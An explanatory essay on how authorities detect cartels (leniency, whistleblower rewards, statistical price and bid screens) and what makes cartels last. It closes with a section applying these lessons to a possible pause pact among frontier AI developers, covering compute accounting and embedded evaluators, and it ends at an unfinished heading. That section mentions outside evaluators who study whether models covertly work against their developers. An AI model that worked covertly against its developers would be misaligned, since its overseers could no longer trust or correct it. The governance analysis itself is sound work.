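Authorities in the United States and Europe have historically relied on confessions by cartel members to find cartels, according to Abrantes-Metz and Bajari's *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications*. Their examples include the cartels in vitamins, graphite electrodes, memory chips and fine art auctions. Daimler, in the diesel case, and AKZO, in the organic peroxides case, escaped fines by reporting their own cartels to the European Commission.

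An authority usually doesn't know which of thousands of markets contain a cartel, whereas a cartel member knows what everyone agreed and wants to find out who is breaking the agreement. To uncover cartels, the authority can offer companies immunity, pay individuals to come forward, or search prices and bids for signs of collusion.

### The race to confess

Leniency means immunity or a reduced penalty for a cartel member that confesses. As a hypothetical example, suppose an authority suspects two companies of having run a cartel that has since ended. If both stay silent, the authority has a 20% chance of proving its case and fining each of them €100 million. If either confesses, the authority is certain to prove its case. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows a company's expected fine in millions of euros.

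| What the company does | Rival stays silent | Rival confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 20 | 100 |
| Confess, with no leniency | 100 | 100 |
| Confess, with immunity for the first company | 0 | 50 |

Without leniency, confessing never reduces the fine, so neither company talks. If the first to confess gets immunity, each company pays less by confessing, whatever its rival does. So both confess and pay an average of €50 million, though they would have paid €20 million each if they could have trusted each other to keep quiet.

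A modest discount wouldn't have this effect. A company whose rival stays silent expects to pay only 20% of the full fine, so confessing is cheaper only if the discount exceeds 80%.

It is harder to get companies to confess while their cartel is still making money. If each company expects another €50 million in profit unless the authority catches it, staying silent is worth 0.8 × 50 − 20 = €20 million as long as the rival also stays silent, while confessing is worth nothing. The company should confess only if it sees more than a 29% chance that its rival will. Leniency therefore works best when cartel members already distrust each other or an investigation has made them nervous.

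The United States made its leniency offer much more attractive in August 1993. The first company to report a cartel before an investigation began would automatically receive immunity, as would its employees who cooperated. Protecting employees matters because the United States imprisons price-fixers. Companies could still qualify after an investigation had started. A separate policy for individuals followed in 1994. In 2005, Scott Hammond, a senior Justice Department official, reported a surge in applications since the reform.

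The European Commission adopted its own program in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002, guaranteeing full immunity to the first company to provide sufficient evidence of a cartel. Companies that come forward later, as Volkswagen did in the diesel case, can get only smaller reductions.

Competition may not return after a confession ends a cartel. Marx and Zhou (2018), in *The Dynamics of Mergers among (Ex)Co-Conspirators in the Shadow of Cartel Enforcement*, examined 28 years of Commission decisions and found that former cartel members merged at a much faster pace after their cartel ended. The leniency program appears to have sped up these mergers.

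### When leniency fails or backfires

Leniency also lowers the fines companies pay when authorities uncover their cartel. In the example, companies that both confess pay half of what they would have paid without leniency. Chen and Harrington (2005) studied this trade-off numerically, in a model where higher prices could affect both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. The most generous program always made collusion harder, but partial leniency could make it easier than no leniency. They classified the US program as partial. They also found that leniency can lower the prices a cartel charges even when it doesn't stop the cartel from forming.

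Members can also use the threat of confession against each other. A member that discovers another cheating on the agreement can report everyone, collect immunity and leave the cheater to pay a fine. If the cheater can't confess first, leniency gives the cartel a way to punish cheating that it would otherwise lack.

By the late 2010s, lawyers and economists were debating whether companies had become less willing to confess. CPI Chronicle (2019), an antitrust periodical, devoted several articles to a "perceived decline" in leniency applications. One proposed cause is private damages claims, because immunity from fines doesn't stop overcharged customers from suing. Suppose customers could recover €60 million from each company in the first example once anyone had proved the cartel existed. If its rival stays silent, a company that confesses pays €60 million in damages, while one that stays silent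 has a 20% chance of paying €160 million in fines and damages, an expected cost of €32 million. Silence is again the cheaper choice for companies that trust each other.

The United States has reduced this problem since 2004 by letting a successful applicant that helps the plaintiffs pay single damages instead of the usual triple. Another proposed cause is the burden of applying to many national authorities at once, since a company in an international cartel exposes itself in other countries when it confesses in one. Applications could also have fallen because companies were forming fewer cartels, in which case the decline would be a success.

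### Paying individuals to come forward

A company's employees may not share its interest in silence. According to the law firm Weil, the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division long offered people who reported cartels immunity but no money. In July 2025, the Justice Department (2025) announced rewards of up to 30% of the criminal fines it recovers. Because the program works through the US Postal Service, the offense must affect the service, its revenues or its property.

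The first reward followed within seven months. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes a $1 million payment in January 2026 to a person who reported bid-rigging in online used-car auctions. The auction company EBLOCK bought a rival platform in November 2020 and failed to promptly stop a conspiracy there. Employees of the platform let another company see competitors' confidential bids, and the two companies agreed on how much each would offer for particular cars. They also placed fake bids in the names of real dealers to push up the price of cars they were selling.

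EBLOCK agreed to pay a fine of $3.28 million, so the informant received roughly the maximum share. The case was connected to the Postal Service because some of the paperwork had gone through the mail. If mailed paperwork is enough, the program could reach many cartels that never sold anything to the Postal Service.

Rewards put pressure on companies as well. Omeed Assefi, a senior official in the division, said the race for leniency is faster now that employees have a reason to report before their employers do. Suppose 20 people at a company know about a cartel and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, by the formula Stigler used for leaked discounts.

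The reward may still be too small for someone risking a career. Rewards start at 15% of the amount recovered, and the case must bring in at least $1 million, so the smallest would be $150,000. An executive who expects to lose $1 million in future earnings by reporting a cartel would need a fine of at least $3.3 million to break even, even with a 30% reward, and would have to be confident of prosecutors winning. US law forbids employers to retaliate against people who report antitrust crimes, but it doesn't require other companies in the industry to hire them.

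### Looking for collusion in prices

A screen is a statistical test that flags markets or bids whose pattern suggests collusion. Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, separates screening from verification, in which investigators check whether costs, demand or some other innocent cause explains the pattern. A screen can start a case, but a US prosecutor normally also needs evidence that the companies coordinated.

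A high price is a poor sign of a cartel. A company may charge well above cost because it holds a patent or because its customers don't shop around, and authorities rarely know what the competitive price would have been. Economists have therefore looked for patterns they can detect without cost data, such as prices that barely move.

A cartel's prices might be unusually stable for two main reasons. If members adjusted prices and sales to each company's costs, a high-cost company could claim to have low costs to get more of the business. Members can avoid this problem by fixing both the price and each company's market share, so stable market shares can be a warning sign too. A cartel may also hold back price changes to avoid making buyers suspicious.

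*A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) measured the difference in a case where prosecutors had already won convictions. Companies had rigged bids for frozen seafood sold to a US military purchasing center in Philadelphia. The economists compared weekly prices for perch fillets during the conspiracy with prices after it collapsed in 1988, leaving out the transition period. They used the price of fresh perch as a measure of cost.

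| Dollars per pound | During the conspiracy | After its collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 3.544 | 2.970 | −16% |
| Standard deviation of price | 0.078 | 0.283 | +263% |
| Average cost | 0.722 | 0.771 | +7% |
| Standard deviation of cost | 0.114 | 0.173 | +52% |

The screen uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. For the price, it was 0.078/3.544 = 0.022 during the conspiracy and 0.283/2.970 = 0.095 afterward, more than four times as high. The coefficient of variation for costs rose by only 42%. The price varied less than the cost during the conspiracy and more once the companies were competing.

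The economists then looked for the same pattern in 1996–2002 prices at more than 260 gasoline stations in and around Louisville, Kentucky. They found no suspicious cluster of neighboring stations with high, steady prices. The most variable station's coefficient was only about one and a half times the least variable station's, a much smaller gap than in the perch case.

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues acknowledged that this result could mean either that the stations were competing or that the screen missed a cartel. They also doubted whether screening was a good use of an authority's limited resources. Evidence from one fish cartel also can't show how steady prices in another industry have to be before they are suspicious.

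### Looking for collusion in bids

Public auctions give investigators more evidence, because investigators often have every company's bid. Harrington recounts that asphalt suppliers in Oklahoma submitted identical bids to the state highway department for years, and that from 1957 every bid was 10.25 cents a gallon. The same suppliers were winning contracts in other states at an average of 6 cents. Any of them could have bid 10.24 cents in Oklahoma, paid at most 2.48 cents for freight and kept 7.76 cents. None did, and the state broke the ties by choosing the nearest supplier, which in effect divided the market among them.

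Few cartels are easy to detect. In the 1970s, the Justice Department set up a unit to investigate identical bids on government contracts. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues report that the unit found no conspiracies in six years.

Economists later tested whether bids respond to costs as they would under competition. Porter and Zona, whose work Harrington reviews, studied auctions to supply milk to schools around Cincinnati. A dairy's costs rise with delivery distance, and the bids of companies not under suspicion rose with it. Two of the three suspected dairies bid less for schools farther away, which would make sense if they colluded near home and had to compete elsewhere. Two of the three suspects had confessed, so the result is good evidence that the test can recognize collusion, but not that it would have found the cartel unaided.

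Another test checks whether companies' bids move together after allowing for everything they could all observe. Bajari and Ye applied it to 138 road-sealing projects in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Of 23 pairs of companies, four failed at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. Three of those pairs rarely bid against each other, leaving one plausible cartel. A further test, which checked whether companies responded to costs in the same way, flagged another pair. All three companies in these two pairs had been implicated in an earlier bid-rigging case.

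### How cartels adapt

Harrington warns that a clever cartel could pass several of these tests. Suppose three companies work out that they would have bid 100, 104 and 110 in a competitive auction, and each adds 20%. Their bids of 120, 124.8 and 132 respond to costs in the same way as the competitive bids and are no more closely related to each other. The coefficient of variation is also unchanged, so a screen for unusually similar bids would miss the conspiracy too.

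Other ways of hiding collusion cost a cartel money. The Cincinnati dairies could have made their bids rise with distance, but only by charging less near home or losing contracts farther away. A new cartel that raises its price from the competitive level slowly enough to look innocent gives up profit in the meantime.

The need to prevent cheating can also limit how a cartel disguises its bids. The designated winner has to bid low enough that no other member is tempted to undercut it. But if the other members all bid far higher, the winner will be tempted to raise its own bid. The cartel can prevent this by having another member bid just above the winner, but two bids that close look suspicious.

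Cartels can avoid close bids, however, if they know authorities look for them. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) reports that close bids are strangely rare in Japanese public auctions. This gap between bids is also suspicious, because a company out for its own profit would raise its bid to take advantage of it. If the company regularly wins at 100 and no rival ever bids between 100 and 103, it could bid 102 and still win. In industries that authorities investigated, the gap was more common before the investigation than after it, which supports the view that it came from collusion.

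A badly designed screen can even help a cartel. In an example from the same paper, companies are too impatient to sustain a high price by themselves. The authority announces it will investigate every company in a market where the winning bid suddenly jumps or drops. If one company undercuts the others, the price collapses and they all face an investigation. The threat of a penalty deters the price cut, so the authority ends up enforcing the cartel's agreement.

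Ortner and colleagues propose tests that a competitive company will almost certainly pass, given enough data, even if its rivals are colluding. A cartel therefore can't use the threat of failing the test to stop members from breaking away and competing. However, such tests will miss any cartel whose bids could have come from competition.

Authorities in Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and Britain use statistical screens. A suspicious result helps investigators get permission for a search and may persuade a nervous company to apply for leniency.

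### Why most leads are false

Even an accurate screen will mostly flag innocent markets if cartels are rare. Harrington makes the point with Bayes' rule, which combines how common cartels are with how strongly the evidence points to one. Let α be the share of markets that contain a cartel, h the chance that the screen flags a cartel, and f the chance that it flags a competitive market. The chance that a flagged market really contains a cartel is then

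αh / (αh + (1 − α)f).

Suppose a screen catches 90% of cartels and wrongly flags only 5% of competitive markets. An authority applies it to 10,000 markets.

| Share of markets with a cartel | Cartels flagged | Competitive markets flagged | Chance that a flagged market has a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

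If 1% of markets contain a cartel and the screen wrongly flags 5% of the others, more than five in six leads are false. For half the leads to be genuine, the authority would have to cut that 5% to 0.9%. It could instead screen only industries with a history of collusion or complaints from buyers, where cartels are more likely.

A second test also helps. If it is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated, 81 cartels and about 25 competitive markets will fail both, so 77% of the remaining leads are genuine. In practice the errors are often related. For example, an industry with steady costs may have both steady prices and steady market shares without any collusion.

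### What the number of cases can show

Authorities count only the cartels they catch, so it is hard to tell whether their methods deter collusion. Suppose a country has 100 active cartels, which end only when the authority uncovers them. Each year the authority uncovers 10% of them and ten new ones form. A reform then raises the detection rate to 16%, reduces new cartels to six a year, or does both.

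| Effect of the reform | Cases in the first year | Cases per year in the long run | Active cartels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Better detection | 16 | 10 | 63 |
| Fewer new cartels | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Both | 16 | 6 | 38 |

Better detection alone eventually removes more than a third of the cartels, but the annual number of cases returns to its original level. The pattern over several years is more informative than the number of cases in any one year. A jump in cases suggests better detection, and a later fall below the original level suggests that fewer cartels are forming.

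Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used this kind of reasoning to judge the 1993 US reform. He modeled how cartels form and end, derived predictions about the number of discoveries, and tested them on all the criminal charges that US prosecutors brought against cartels over 20 years. Discoveries rose after the reform and then fell, which fits the view that leniency improved both detection and deterrence. But another change in enforcement around the same time could have produced a similar pattern.

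The evidence for Europe is weaker. In a 2009 study, Brenner found no sign that the Commission's program was effective, while Ormosi's 2014 estimates suggest a small improvement in detection.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because researchers can see every agreement participants make. Leniency generally led to fewer cartels, more confessions and lower average prices. In some experiments, though, cartels formed under leniency charged higher prices than those formed without it, perhaps because only the most committed groups still took the risk. Most of these studies let participants exchange only preset messages about prices, whereas executives can talk for years and build trust.

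The lack of data on undetected cartels also distorts what economists know about how cartels work, including how long they last. Screens can have the same bias. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues designed theirs around a frozen perch conspiracy that prosecutors had already exposed, and other cartels may have stayed hidden because their prices look nothing like the prices in that case.

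## Conditions under which monitoring worked

In most published samples, the average cartel lasted between four and ten years. Levenstein and Suslow compared these samples in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and added case studies of 19 industries. For *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), they collected data on 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990.

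| Sample | Average life (years) |
|---|---|
| International cartels, 1888–1984 | 7.3 |
| International cartels, 1920–1939 | 8.3 |
| The same sample, without cartels that the Second World War cut short | 3.7 |
| US prosecutions, 1950–1969 | 7.5 |
| Legal Japanese export cartels | 10 |
| The 81 convicted cartels | 8.1 |

Cartel lifespans varied widely. Just under 10% of the 81 cartels lasted two years or less, while a third of those that survived five years also survived ten. In the industry case studies, the median lifespan was six years but the mean was 14, because a few cartels lasted for decades. New companies don't last much longer. In one US survey, 61.5% left their market within five years.

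The averages also depend on when researchers decide a cartel has ended. European steelmakers made agreements in 1926, 1930, 1931 and 1933 that lasted four years, six months, two months and six years, respectively. These could count as four cartels or one. Levenstein and Suslow treat the American railroad cartel of the 1880s as three episodes averaging 1.7 years. If its price wars were punishments, as Green and Porter proposed, it was one longer-lived cartel.

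### What ended them

| Cause | 71 cartels, 1920–1939 | 50 episodes in case studies | 81 convicted cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 24%, including open disputes | Under 10% | 7% |
| Failure to agree on terms | Included above | About a quarter | Not counted separately |
| Entry by outsiders | 15% | Just over a third | 9% |
| Legal action, including confessions | 18% | Just over 10% | 81% |
| War or another outside shock | 42% | 15% | Not counted separately |

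Two older studies of international cartels attributed 44% and 59% of breakdowns to cheating or disagreement. Much of the gap between these figures and the 7% in the last column exists because the older studies counted secret cheating and open arguments over market shares together. Better monitoring can expose hidden sales, but it can't resolve a member's open demand for a larger quota. Bargaining problems affected nearly every cartel in the case studies.

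Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating was a problem in many of the 81 cartels but didn't end them. About 79% of the 81 exchanged sales information, which may be why cheating destroyed so few. But they found no significant link between monitoring and survival. The cartels that didn't exchange sales information may have sold in markets where members could follow each other's business without it, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of monitoring.

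A cartel that seems to have ended because a member confessed may also have been failing already for economic reasons. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, confessed to a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, that had almost stopped affecting prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, refused to join. It kept quiet about another cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Shell reported a wax cartel a month after the cartel's members had failed to agree on prices.

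### What the samples leave out

The US prosecutions and the 81 convicted cartels include only cartels that authorities caught, so their average lifespan can be longer or shorter than the average for all cartels. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of every 100 new cartels are fragile and 20 are sturdy. Each year, half of the fragile ones and 5% of the sturdy ones collapse, and the authorities uncover another 10% of the fragile ones. The table shows what happens if the authorities uncover sturdy cartels at the same rate or at a much lower one.

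| Yearly chance of uncovering a sturdy cartel | Average life of all cartels (years) | Average life of uncovered cartels (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 3.6 |

In the first case, 73 of the 100 cartels collapse before anyone finds them. If cheating ended most of those, a study of convicted cartels would greatly understate how often cheating destroys cartels. In the second case, the sample misses the most successful cartels. Harrington and Wei's *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* uses a model of how cartels form, end and are discovered to estimate how large such biases could be.

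Changes in enforcement affect the samples too. A crackdown first breaks up the weakest cartels, so the ones authorities find next tend to be older. Among the 81 cartels, those that ended after 1998 had lasted longer than those that ended between 1995 and 1998. Over a longer period, stronger deterrence should shorten cartels' lives. In a different sample of global cartels, Connor (2011) shows that duration fell slowly by year of discovery.

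The recorded dates of cartels are uncertain as well. Prosecutors can only date a cartel from the earliest agreement they can document, and in US plea bargains they negotiate the official period privately with the defendants. Case studies avoid some of these problems, but historians tend to choose cartels that lasted a long time or left good records.

Legal cartels had less reason to hide. In *Cartels Uncovered*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018) studied Finnish manufacturing from 1951 to 1990, when cartels were legal but the records didn't always show whether an industry had one. They used a hidden Markov model to estimate, from the years with evidence, how often cartels formed and ended and how likely an industry was to have one in the other years. They found that cartels tended to last once formed, and that by 1990 almost every industry had one.

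The Finnish cartels are the best evidence that the long lifespans of known cartels don't just reflect how prosecutors find cases. But these cartels were legal, so they didn't face the risk of prosecution that illegal ones do, and a legal agreement can survive on paper after members stop following it. A British government survey found that in some industries, members had carried out their agreements only partly or not at all.

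### Members, costs and products

A cartel with few members should be easier to sustain. Suppose n equal firms share a monopoly profit, and a cheater can take all of it for one period, after which nobody earns anything. A firm that complies earns 1/n of the profit every period, so complying pays only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. In Stigler's theory, cheating is also harder to trace when there are more sellers.

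The evidence is mixed on whether cartels last longer when they have fewer members or operate in more concentrated industries. In Richard Posner's 1970 survey of US prosecutions, 52% of the 79 conspiracies with ten or fewer firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the 28 larger ones. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. George Hay and Daniel Kelley's survey of 65 US cases found that most conspiracies lasting ten years or more were in highly concentrated industries. Among the 81 convicted cartels, neither the number of members nor concentration had a clear effect, but most of these industries were already very concentrated.

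Levenstein and Suslow suggest several reasons for the conflict. A handful of firms may be able to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, while a large conspiracy is easier to catch. Collusion can also keep weak firms in business, which makes an industry less concentrated. Large cartels often relied on a trade association, as did 44% of the conspiracies in Posner's survey. George Symeonidis's study of 151 British industries found that collusion became more common as concentration rose, but only up to a certain level of concentration.

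Members with similar costs find it easier to agree on a price. A firm with unit costs of 50 will usually want a lower price than one with unit costs of 80. American macaroni makers couldn't collude even under the codes of the 1930s, and one study attributes this to large differences in their costs. Two surveys of international cartels found that cartels whose members were similar in size and cost raised prices more. However, a large low-cost producer can hold a cartel together by cutting its own output when demand falls.

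Standard products make it easier to compare prices, and frequent small orders limit what a cheater can gain before rivals respond. About 40 manufacturers of electrical equipment fixed US prices in the 1950s. Customers ordered switchgear often and in small amounts, so the companies used a formula to rotate the winning bid every two weeks. A single order for turbine generators could make up a year's sales, which didn't suit a formula, so the companies had to keep negotiating. But standard products can also make cheating more tempting, since customers will readily switch to a slightly cheaper supplier.

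Stigler expected large buyers to undermine cartels. Andrew Dick's study of legal US export cartels supports this, although it measured the size of importing countries rather than of individual customers. The study of 81 cartels found no clear effect. Some large buyers benefited from a cartel. In the Netherlands, major road builders colluded with suppliers of bitumen, the binder in road surfaces, to get bigger rebates than their smaller competitors.

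### Demand, entry and patience

A sudden loss of sales is better evidence of cheating when demand is steady, and Harrington and Skrzypacz's reporting scheme requires steady demand. Green and Porter's model predicts price wars after unexpected falls in demand, but Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued that booms are more dangerous for cartels, because a cheater gains the most when sales are high. Even an intact cartel may then have to lower its price during a boom to keep members from cheating.

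Suslow found that uncertain demand shortened the lives of interwar cartels and mattered more than industry structure. Dick found that export cartels broke up more often in downturns they could anticipate, while unexpected changes had no effect, which is hard to reconcile with Green and Porter's model. Among the 81 more recent cartels, recessions, growth and exchange rates made little or no difference to how long they lasted. But those cartels never faced a downturn like the Great Depression, and world GDP is a crude measure of demand for a product such as citric acid.

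Entry by new competitors is a clearer danger, because outsiders take sales from members that keep the agreement, which makes future cooperation less valuable and cheating more tempting. China's share of world vitamin B6 production rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up the following year. American salt producers tried repeatedly to collude in the nineteenth century, but new competitors could enter so easily that each agreement collapsed within a year or two. Some cartels fought entrants on price, as in merchant shipping, where cartels typically cut prices by half for about three months on the routes an entrant had chosen.

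The risk that a cartel will break up grows as it ages, because outsiders need time to respond to high prices. Dick estimated that an export cartel was 28% to 48% more likely to break up in its tenth year than in its fifth.

Financial trouble makes members impatient. When a member earned too little to cover its interest payments, a cartel was about 3.4 times as likely to break up for reasons other than outside antitrust action. But only about 4% of the observations included such a member, so the estimate depends on few cases.

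The same study found no effect from market interest rates. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, however, examined more than 500 US cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that they broke up more often when real interest rates were high. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the international study used a Treasury bill rate that was not adjusted for inflation.

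### Revising the terms

The strongest results in the study of 81 cartels concern how members handled disputes. A hazard ratio compares the yearly risk of breakup with and without some feature, so 0.5 means that cartels with the feature had half the risk of those without it.

| Feature | Breakup from within, including confessions | Breakup by outside antitrust action |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation scheme | 0.14 | Not tested |
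| Active trade association | 0.22 | 2.52 |
| Actual punishment of a member | 4.11 | 0.39 |

Cartels with a compensation scheme had about a seventh of the risk of breaking up from within that cartels without one had. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.03 to 0.61 times the risk. It may also overstate the benefit, because the study recorded whether a cartel ever had a scheme but not when it adopted one, and a cartel that collapsed after a year had little time to adopt one.

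That bias can't explain why cartels that punished members were more likely to break up, because long-lived cartels also had more time to punish someone. More likely, members already in serious disagreement were more inclined to retaliate. The result therefore doesn't show that the threat of punishment is useless, and nearly all the cartels relied on it. Trade associations helped members communicate and settle disputes, but they also left evidence for prosecutors.

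Some cartels learned from experience. After a decade of largely unsuccessful negotiations, Swedish brewers formed a cartel with better controls in 1894. Another, formed in 1906 and supported by a stronger trade association, lasted 50 years. In Britain before the Second World War, cartels rarely renewed their agreements without substantially changing their organization or penalties.

### Why innovation is hard on cartels

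Innovation makes quotas outdated. In the earlier example of a cartel whose members each earned 10 by complying, the agreement held if δ was at least 0.571. Suppose one member develops a much better product, but its quota still limits it to 10. It could now earn 30 by cheating and 8 after a collapse, so it complies only if δ is at least (30 − 10)/(30 − 8) = 0.909. If it would earn 12 after a collapse, it does better without the agreement. Monitoring can't change that, so the others have to offer it a larger quota.

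New products also make violations harder to define. Members can easily compare prices for the same grade of citric acid, but a higher price for a better machine may still be a discount. New technology can also help an outsider compete successfully against a cartel, as Monsanto did with a new liquid version of methionine.

Few studies test these effects directly. Symeonidis found that British firms colluded less often in industries that spent heavily on research and advertising. A survey of 54 international cartels attributed about 9% of breakdowns to technological change, including the breakdowns of cartels in rubber, zinc, sulfur and nitrates. However, an oil cartel among the case studies survived technological change. Makers of memory chips also colluded in a fast-moving industry, though their products were largely interchangeable. Customers who sued alleged that Samsung used the phrase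 "As You Give, So Shall You Receive" to tell its sales staff to share information promptly.

The table summarizes how each condition helps a cartel and how good the evidence is.

| Condition | How it helps | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | Easier detection and a larger share of future profit for each member | Mixed, because large cartels often used trade associations |
| Similar costs | Easier agreement on prices and quotas | Limited |
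| Standard products | Easier detection, though cheating may also pay more | Weak |
| Frequent small sales | Less to gain from each violation and faster punishment | Weak, mainly from one conspiracy |
| Steady demand | Fewer false alarms | Mixed: strong for interwar cartels, little effect in recent ones |
| Little outside entry | Higher future profit from complying | Fairly strong |
| Patient members | Future punishment matters more | Moderate for financial distress, conflicting for interest rates |
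| Ability to revise terms | Fewer disputes and less need for price wars | Fairly strong association, but the cause is uncertain |
| Slow innovation | Quotas and product comparisons stay valid | Thin |

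## What carries over to AI developers

Few companies build the most capable AI models, which should make an agreement among them easier to keep. Six companies signed the White House accord, including Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. By the earlier formula, six equal firms can sustain an agreement if their discount factor is at least 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, a threshold patient companies could meet.

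Other conditions look worse. Lysine is the same whoever makes it, but AI models differ, and even one company's progress is hard to measure. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 once METR included other companies' models. If a pact capped the speed of improvement, members could keep disputing whether anyone had broken it.

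AI also changes much faster than citric acid did. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles about every four months. If a developer secretly kept to this trend while its rivals paused, its systems could complete tasks 1.7 times as long after three months and eight times as long after a year.

Outsiders are a further problem. They include developers in China and anyone who builds on open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters for others to run and modify. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. Suppose, to use invented figures, that outsiders are eight months behind and keep improving at their current speed. After a six-month pause, the members would still be two months ahead, but after a year they would be four months behind. Outsiders that learn from the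 leaders' models might also slow down, and the members would then lose less of their lead.

Rivals can see each other's releases but little of what comes before them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues explain that a state can use satellite images and intelligence to follow another's investments in computing and power, but can't reliably learn what the computers are doing. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release.

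No developer pact has operated yet, so the scores below are inferences from the cartel record and not findings about AI.

| Condition | Frontier AI in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | About half a dozen leading companies | Good |
| Comparability of models | Measurements of progress vary widely | Poor |
| Pace of change | Task length doubles about every four months | Poor |
| Outsiders | Chinese developers and users of open-weight models | Poor |
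| What rivals can observe | Releases and large data centers, but not training runs or internal use | Good for limits on release, poor for limits on research |

### Counting chips instead of sales

Most of the tools cartels used have a rough counterpart in AI. Researchers have proposed many of these counterparts for treaties between governments, without drawing on the example of cartels.

| In a cartel | In a developer pact | Main weakness |
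|---|---|---|
| Quota | A limit on computing, a waiting period before internal use, or a test that a model must pass | Better algorithms make computing limits outdated |
| Sales report | A register of what each chip did | It may leave out some chips |
| Auditor | An embedded evaluator or a data-center inspector | The company decides how much the auditor sees |
| Penalty | A payment, a smaller computing allowance or a blocked release | It may come after the cheater has gained its lead |

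Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how "compute accounting" could check a limit on training:

1. Inspectors visit the data centers, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.
2. The operator keeps a register of what the chips did.
3. Verifiers check the register, for example by re-running part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust.
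4. The operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and verifiers can account for 66 million of those hours. If a forbidden run takes 20 million chip-hours, the 6 million missing from one month aren't enough. But after four months, 24 million are missing, and the company could have completed the run. If a better algorithm halves the computing required, two months are enough.

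This approach partly solves the lysine cartel's problem of hidden sales, because a developer that accounts for nearly all its chips can show that it had too little computing power left for a large hidden training run. As with the East Texas certificates, officials would watch a bottleneck instead of every possible site. Scher and Thiergart consider the chip supply chain narrow enough to monitor, but they are less confident about finding secret data centers, especially as developers learn to spread one training run across many small sites.

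Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of these tools need years of research, though inspectors with enough access could often do without the missing technology. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules for computing in data centers today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make verification possible. Both works assume that the cheater may be a government with enormous resources. Less demanding verification would probably be enough for a pact among companies in one country.

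### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators already exist and offer some evidence of how an auditor might work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The evaluators see commercially sensitive details about computing and training that Anthropic won't publish, and they publish their conclusions. In a pact, the same arrangement could assure rivals that a developer had complied while keeping its progress private, which Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory favors.

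The drawback is that rivals have to trust the evaluator. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR interviewed about 15 employees, but Lorica notes that it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

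OpenAI's program is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for several of the four outside groups:

- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run.
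- Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
- OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

These terms may suit a study of how models behave, but they would be too weak to police a pact, because a developer could break it in a training run the evaluators weren't examining. Cartel auditors had the same problem when they checked only the invoices a member chose to show them. An evaluator must be able to choose what to examine, including records the company hasn't offered.

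It also needs to be independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says developers shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying one of its four evaluators, Goodfire, for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have reason to be lenient.

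Finally, someone has to act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. OPEC's monitoring committee, for example, usually knew which members were overproducing but couldn't fine them.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

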